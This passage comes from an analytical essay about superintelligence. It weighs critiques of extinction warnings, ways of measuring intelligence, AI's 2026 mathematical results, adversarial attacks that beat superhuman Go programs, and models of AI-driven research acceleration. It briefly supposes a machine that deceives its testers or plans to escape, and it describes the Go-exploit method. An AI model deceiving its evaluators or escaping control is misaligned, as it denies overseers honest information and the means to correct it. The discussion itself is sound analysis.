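The report also argues that warnings of extinction act as advertising by making flawed systems seem all-powerful, and that they encourage an arms race with China. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that AI firms calling for safety rules would benefit from them, because the rules would make it harder for new companies to compete. Weapons makers would benefit too, by warning that China or Russia could get superintelligence first. Lindsay, who studies military technology, is more worried about ordinary mistakes,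 such as a country starting a long war because it trusted its AI too much.

These arguments are about who benefits from a claim, which doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people worry about fires, but the danger of fire is real. Nearly everyone in the debate can also make the same accusation. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who has a lot of money in AI, calling some of the people who warn about it "self-interested opportunists". It also quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told Congress that outsiders often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it as an "entirely serious goal". Their sincerity means that marketing can't fully explain their claims, although the claims could still be wrong.

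AI Now does offer some evidence against the claim itself. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was a good reason for doubt then, but it is weaker evidence in late 2026, and a different approach might still succeed. The report also cites scholars who think AI can't create anything, only remix what people have made. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it would be hard to call it a remix, although a mathematician also worked on it.

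The claim that extinction warnings help the industry is only partly convincing. A warning that a product is powerful enough to kill everyone may well attract investors. But some of the people giving these warnings want governments to ban superintelligence, so they are probably not trying to promote it. The objection is stronger against companies that describe the danger and then ask for money to build superintelligence, arguing that someone less careful will otherwise build it first.

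AI Now's argument about excuses holds even if AGI is coming. A government that expects AGI in 2030 still has to decide what to do about hiring software that discriminates today. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people a month. Waiting four years for a better system would mean 48,000 wrong rejections, and AGI would not give those people the jobs they missed.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

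Present and future harms often have the same causes. Companies release systems they don't fully understand because they fear a competitor will do it first, and outsiders can't examine the systems properly. This is how a hospital could end up with a tool that misses most cases of sepsis, and how a company could one day release a machine that deceives its testers. Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would help with both kinds of harm. The *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor agree on the need for audits.

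Other remedies help with only one kind of harm. A limit on the computing power used for training would not help someone rejected by a hiring program, and a test for racial bias would not reveal that a machine was planning to escape. Liability helps with both kinds, but less with catastrophes, because a company may not be able to pay for a disaster that ruins a country.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about catastrophic risks from AI makes people care less about its immediate harms. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned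 about immediate harms overall.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence against AI Now's version, which is mainly about governments and investors. Reading a few headlines is not much like hearing from lobbyists for several years. A legislature also has limited time, even if its voters can worry about both problems, so a committee that spends a whole session on superintelligence may never get to a bill on hiring software.

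The AI Now Institute and Bostrom are closer on one point than the objection suggests, because both worry about whom advanced AI would serve. The institute fears that AGI would further concentrate power in the few companies that already control the data and computers, and Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might serve only the people who commissioned it. Rules that made those companies answer to the public would be useful even if they never built a superintelligence.

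## Is there one scale on which AI can pass human intelligence?

Intelligence is harder to compare than height, because a machine may be brilliant at mathematics and bad at booking a train ticket. It is then unclear what "more intelligent than humans" means. Good and Bostrom avoided part of this problem by requiring a machine to surpass humans at everything, or practically everything. Other researchers have tried to find a single scale.

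### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn the definition into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the *agent*, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.
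- μ is an *environment*, such as a game or a maze, that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
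- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gets most of its score from simple environments. Deep Blue can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe, so it would score very low. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score lower than a crude program that only remembers which actions have brought rewards before.

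They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess that the next is 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor. That seems right, because a good rule for guessing the next number isn't obviously a good rule for deciding which abilities matter. Under these weights, being able to run a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a hospital is a very complicated environment.

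Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some shorter programs will still be running when checked, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs and testing the agent on the environments those programs describe.

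The score also depends on the *reference machine*, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Suppose one language needs 10 bits to describe tic-tac-toe and 30 bits to describe a certain maze, while another needs 30 for tic-tac-toe and 10 for the maze. One agent can only play perfect tic-tac-toe, and another can only solve the maze. The tic-tac-toe player scores about a million times higher than the maze solver in the first language and about a million times lower in the second. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter much less for highly intelligent agents, provided the language is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

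The formula shows that a single scale is possible in principle. The highest score belongs to an imaginary agent called AIXI, which makes the best possible use of everything it has observed. But the formula can't be used to tell whether AI has passed people. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score nearly as well, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses.

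### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the search for a scale that covers every environment is a mistake. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that all intelligence is specialized. A human brain is good at the problems that human bodies and societies pose, and an octopus with a human brain would probably die within days. Intelligence also depends on its surroundings. A physicist relies on books, instruments and colleagues, and the same brain would have discovered very little physics ten thousand years ago.

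In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. If two people play chess equally well, but one has practiced for 50 hours and the other for 5,000, the one who practiced less is more intelligent by this measure. This explains why Deep Blue seems unintelligent even though it beat the world champion. Its programmers had built in most of its skill, so it had learned very little.

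How efficiently a machine learns matters less to the claims about superintelligence than how well it performs afterwards. A machine might need a million examples to learn engineering when a student needs a hundred. If it then designed better bridges than any engineer, the engineers' faster learning would be no reason to hire them instead.

Chollet is right that no agent is best in every possible environment, but people and machines compete only in the actual world. A company choosing between a machine and an accountant cares how well each would do the job, and their performance in other environments doesn't affect that choice.

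### Better at every task that matters

An agent that is better than another at every task that matters is superior even if no single scale measures both. The table shows scores out of 100 for a hypothetical person and a hypothetical machine on four tasks.

| Task | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 40 | 90 |
| Diagnose a patient | 70 | 80 |
| Negotiate a contract | 60 | 65 |
| Repair a boiler | 80 | 30 |

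The machine has the higher average, 66 to 62.5, but if boiler repair counts double, the person leads, 66 to 59. Someone with a broken boiler and the head of a mathematics department could reasonably disagree about whether the machine or the person is more capable.

Now suppose the machine improves at boilers and scores 85. It is then ahead on all four tasks, so it would win whatever the weights were. Nobody now has to decide how many theorems are worth one boiler, because each comparison is within a single task.

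This reply works, and it fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It also explains why a chess program isn't more intelligent than its programmers, who are still better at everything except chess. But the verdict then depends on which tasks are on the list. People can keep adding tasks to deny that machines are superior, or leave some out, such as work on boilers, to announce superintelligence.

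Some abilities are also hard to measure with a scored task. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that intelligence tests leave out choosing worthwhile goals, judging when to give up on them, and noticing that a problem rests on a bad assumption. These belong on the list because an inventor needs all of them. He also includes hunger, pain and other bodily experiences, which is less convincing. They may well shape how people think, but that doesn't show a machine needs them to think as well as people do.

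### How uneven AI was in late 2026

No AI system in late 2026 was ahead on every reasonable list, although systems were improving fast on tests that had been very hard for them. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

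On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra got 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

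It is debatable which score shows how intelligent Astra is. A person who plays better with a notebook hasn't become more intelligent, but we wouldn't judge a scientist's ability by what she can do without paper. The 37-point gap supports Chollet's view that ability depends on surroundings. It is also a reason to be careful with claims that a model can't do something, because the model may only need a better harness.

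METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on various tasks, most of them in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, this *time horizon* was about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons, so the 16-hour figure reflects the limit of the test.

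Measuring AI in hours does not give a single scale, because a model can have very different horizons in different kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated that the best models had a horizon of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR thought poor tools might be part of the reason.

Models have since caught up on some tests of computer use. OSWorld, published in 2024, gives them ordinary tasks such as editing a spreadsheet with a mouse and keyboard. People completed 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. The people tested were students who had not seen the tasks before, so a model that beats them may still be worse than an experienced office worker.

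All these tests mostly measure how often a model succeeds, which leaves out whether anyone can rely on it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes a study by his team that scored models on both. The team used two sets of tasks and models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They measured reliability in four ways:

- *Consistency*: does the model get the same result when it repeats a task?
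- *Robustness*: does it cope with small changes in its surroundings?
- *Calibration*: can it tell afterwards whether it did the task correctly?
- *Operational safety*: when it fails, can someone undo the damage?

Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices and a model that processes 70 percent of them correctly. If the model always succeeds with domestic invoices and always fails with foreign ones, the company can give it the domestic ones without checking its work. If it fails at random, somebody has to check all 1,000.

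The study is good evidence that AI progress was uneven, but it would be more informative if it included human scores for comparison. People also make different mistakes on different days and often think they did well when they didn't.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI is strongest in mathematics, where in autumn 2026 it produced results that would have made any mathematician famous. Several concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Most of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The table shows how far others had checked the proofs by early December.

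| Result | Announced | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean accepts the code, and a Cambridge team leader thinks it contains a solution | A written paper that matches the code |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs | Checks of the rest, which OpenAI says may contain errors |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five outside physicists matched the Lean code to the problem | The written proof, and the second half of the problem |
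| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it | A full account that people can read |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | None outside the team reported by 22 November | Part of the numerical evidence |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid with a smooth external force acting on it. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once and took 88 hours.

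OpenAI started the attempt after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. Knowing that a problem can be solved is a valuable hint, because most people who work on a famous problem never find out whether they are wasting their time.

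Checking the result has been harder than running the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Buckmaster and Alpöge later claimed to have proved a harder version, with no outside force on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that they have not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

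OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, settles only half of its prize problem. It shows that the theory is mathematically sound, but not that the theory predicts only particles with mass. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the five physicists as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

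The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked most thoroughly, and it is no longer just a claim. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the real hypothesis rather than an easier statement with the same name. Several separate programs then checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

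The remaining doubts are about whether people understand the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December no journal had published a complete readable version and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. Even Alpöge, who chose the approach, does not fully understand it and says that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

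These results make it hard to deny that AI can outperform nearly everyone at proving theorems. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2050.

Klainerman, who wrote before the Riemann proof, argues that even correct proofs don't show that AI is better at mathematics as a whole. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory changed algebra while most people forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI has shown that it can do what Abel did, but not what Galois did.

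That was a fair reading of the evidence in December, but it may not stay fair for long. It can take years to tell whether an idea will change a field, and nobody had yet had time to study the 17 million lines. Mathematicians who do may find a new theory that Claude did not name, or only an enormous calculation.

### How people beat the best Go programs

Go shows that a machine can be far better than people at a task and still lose to them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Programs kept improving, and within a few years nobody expected a human to beat the best of them in an even game.

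In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 percent of its games. It let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounded the KataGo stones that formed the circle. KataGo didn't seem to respond to the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. He also beat Leela Zero, another leading program.

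KataGo beats human champions, champions beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No single ranking fits these results, even though Go is one game with clear rules and a definite winner.

Repairing the weakness was difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on examples of the trick, training against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. One such attacker won 91 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that KataGo's developers had trained to resist the trick.

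KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, since it would beat any professional who didn't know the trick. But its results against opponents who play normally are a poor guide to how it does against someone looking for a weakness. This matters more outside Go. A program that makes better loan decisions than any banker is not much use if a fraudster can find one sentence that makes it approve everything.

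### What would show general superiority

In a convincing test of general superiority, outsiders would choose the tasks after the developers had finished the system, so that nobody could prepare it for them. The tasks would have to be varied, including fixing boilers as well as proving theorems. On each task, the system would compete against the best human team, working with its usual tools. The system would also have to repeat each task many times, because one success in a hundred attempts may only be luck.

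The testers should then pay people to spend several months looking for weaknesses in the system. A reasonable standard is that the system should be no easier to fool than the specialists it would replace. Requiring that these people find no weaknesses would be unfair, since human experts fall for optical illusions and con artists.

The hardest ability to test is choosing what to work on. Testers could give the system and a human laboratory the same budget and a broad field, such as battery chemistry, and see whose work other people end up using. If the system won in most fields without human direction, that would be far better evidence for the last-invention claim than another proof that solves a problem people chose. But the test would take years, and companies are unlikely to wait for the results before they use the system.

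Some conclusions about superintelligence don't require such a test. A machine better than people at persuasion and computer security could be extremely dangerous even if it did worse than them on most of the list. Someone worried about that machine should test those two abilities first and can ignore unrelated ones, such as repairing a boiler.

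## Would AI that does AI research keep accelerating?

AI research doesn't require every human skill, so an AI could start improving its successors long before it surpassed people at everything. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress would speed up only if the machines got better at research faster than the research got harder.

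### When progress speeds up

Suppose that AI has taken over all AI research, and that a system twice as capable does the work of twice as many researchers. Suppose also that capability depends on all the research so far:

A = E<sup>r</sup>

- A is the capability of the software.
- E is the *cumulative research effort*, such as the total number of researcher-years.
- r is the *returns to research*, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

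If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as capable. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple before capability doubles even once. The time that each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. For A to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so it does the same amount of work in half the time.
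4. So each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | New effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of each doubling in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … |

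Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Taken literally, this means capability becomes infinite after about 41 months, so the model has to fail before then.

An r slightly above 1 would not feel like an explosion. With r = 1.1, the tenth doubling would still take nearly seven months and end almost eight years after the start.

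The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that AI has replaced every researcher, whereas people would slow the process down if they still had to do part of the work. It omits the computers and data that research needs, and the months it takes to train a new AI system. It counts a thousand copies of one program as a thousand researchers. It also keeps r constant, although r would have to fall below 1 eventually, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

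### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

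Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry kept putting in more people and money. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline in productivity, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

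He also expects bottlenecks. If an AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these would become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Physical limits and cost could also slow the acceleration. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips overheat. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

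Thorstad accepts that AI might improve very fast for a while, but he argues that fast growth usually stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

### Why harder ideas don't rule out acceleration

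Bloom's figures show that ideas for better chips became harder to find, but they still imply an r of about 5, well above 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, or roughly four doublings, to make up for the fall in research productivity. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings in transistors. If a chip with twice as many transistors could have done the work of twice as many chip designers, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply.

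Thorstad's separate objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers improve, fits this problem better. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This objection is more serious than the one about fishing because it challenges the assumption that twice the capability means twice the workforce.

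AI software can improve by needing less computing power. If it needs half as much, the same computers can run twice as many copies, which doubles the workforce without making any copy more intelligent.

It is less clear whether twice as many copies would do twice as much research. *rebooting the singularity* is a forum post announcing a reply to Thorstad by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author. A commenter on the post objected that identical copies don't bring new ideas as new colleagues do. Davidson's co-author answered that copies of an imaginary engineer, Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for worse and worse candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but expected a company full of Avas to share all her blind spots.

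Both points seem right, and they matter at different scales. Ten Avas would probably be better than Ava and the next nine people on the list, but a million Avas might all make the same mistake. A company could reduce that danger by running several different models.

Davidson and his co-author also argue that a weaker version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying. A process can produce large gains even while it slows down. Suppose that r is only 0.5, that software doubles in capability every 12 months, and that automation suddenly makes the workforce 100 times as large. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work, the next doubling takes 0.12 months, and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before. Software would double seven times in about 15 months, making it 128 times as capable. The eighth doubling would take another 15 months. Progress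 would be slowing down throughout, as Thorstad expects, but the first 15 months might still be more than most governments could cope with.

Physical limits are a weaker objection in the short run, because better software doesn't require smaller transistors or new factories. Nobody knows how much AI could improve through software alone. Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem, and researchers have studied the computing power bottleneck most.

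### Whether computing power limits research

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million automated researchers with no more computers than before might spend most of their time waiting to use them. But they might still speed up research by finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which comparison is right from AI companies' spending. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the company can easily replace staff with computing power or the reverse, and whether progress accelerates depends on r as before. If it is below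 1, a growing workforce soon stops helping, and an explosion is possible only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year. One version of its model gave an elasticity of 2.58, and the other gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

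The two versions differ in how they measure what researchers need. The first counts raw computing power, while the second counts *frontier experiments*, which are tests on models nearly as large as the company's largest. Suppose that a company gets 100 times as much computing power for research, but its largest model also grows to need 100 times as much. The company then has 100 times as much of what its researchers need by the first measure, but it can run only as many frontier experiments as before.

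Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies bought enormous amounts of it, which suggests that they can use it in place of staff. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments, and staff took up a shrinking share of their spending, which suggests that staff can't replace experiments.

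Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different figure, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

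The dispute is about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If they could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. But that gain would come only once, and progress would later hit the same limit. To keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave. More efficient software wouldn't remove the limit by itself, because it makes frontier models and experiments more efficient by the same proportion.

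### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent recent case for taking an explosion seriously is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They review existing evidence, without reporting new experiments, and conclude that it is preliminary and mixed, but consistent with an explosion driven by software alone.

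Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of words, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for errors. Leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate depends on the assumption that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the models of 2026, which may be optimistic.

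For the returns to research, they rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, the same Whitfill who studied computing power. Its best estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about a year and a half.

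The estimates are much less certain than they sound. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values below 1, and in one of those it goes from 0.38 to 2.71. So the data don't rule out progress slowing down.

The year and a half also depends on an assumption about how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. To get 76 percent, Chan and colleagues average estimates in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, but the paper also lists duplicated effort among the things that could slow progress. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress, and r stayed the same, the pace would take about 23 months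 to increase tenfold. That is still very fast, but the timing depends a lot on numbers that nobody knows well.

Chan and colleagues discuss several other problems with r:

- Existing estimates measure how much computing power it takes to *train* a model. The size of an automated workforce depends on how much it takes to *run* one.
- Companies were buying far more computing power throughout the period that the estimates cover. Some algorithms only work well on a large scale, so part of the apparent progress in software may really be due to bigger computers. This makes r look too high.
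- Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run. This makes r look too low.
- Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors of papers, who may not be the people responsible for the progress.

The second problem is the most serious for the explosion argument, which is about what would happen if software had to improve without many more computers.

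Training time could also slow progress. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company can't complete a new generation of models every five weeks in the usual way. It could instead keep improving one model after its main training, or find ways to train a new model to the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

Data is a similar problem. They expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, because a program can test whether a change makes training faster. Biology is less like this, because experiments are slow and often give unclear results.

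### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Chan and colleagues mainly ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, ask whether AI is already improving itself enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. They conclude that it isn't, though this feedback seems to be getting stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Judging by past models, raising the score by a point takes software about 15 percent more efficient. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1, so software that is 15 percent more efficient takes 15 percent more research effort. The feedback therefore sustains itself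 only if a model one point better makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI made little difference to researchers' productivity at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. To reach that threshold, Claude would have had to make staff more than nine times as productive.

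Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower than 9 percent. But that figure is an average over a year and a half, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies rarely devote so much of a scarce resource to something that doesn't help them, so this growth suggests that the AI was useful, though it doesn't prove it.

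The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the threshold is between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent might already be enough. The two studies define research effort differently, so this comparison is rough. Still, it is too early to be confident that the feedback is too weak.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model consists of two steps that each cost $50 million, and that AI can only improve the first. Even if AI makes that step free, training still costs $50 million, so its efficiency only doubles. They think AI will improve fastest at work that is easy to check, so it might get much better at AI research without getting much better at most other jobs.

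Klainerman is more skeptical. He accepts that programs can already improve parts of themselves. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that shortened the training of language models by 1 percent. But he thinks that improving some parts under human direction is radically different from a process that keeps itself going. He compares creating such a process to trying to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but reactions that work separately often fail together.

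The comparison is a useful warning that progress on the parts doesn't guarantee a working whole. But chemists have to start a living process that doesn't exist yet, whereas people already do AI research. Companies can replace those people one task at a time and check whether the research still works. Klainerman also argues that the great advances in science were new ways of thinking, which nobody can produce by maximizing a score. That may be true, but progress could accelerate for years without such advances if ordinary improvements were enough.

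### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The table shows figures from Chan and colleagues and from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025 | Writing code is only part of research |
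| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March | Doesn't show whether research got faster |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't necessarily better code |
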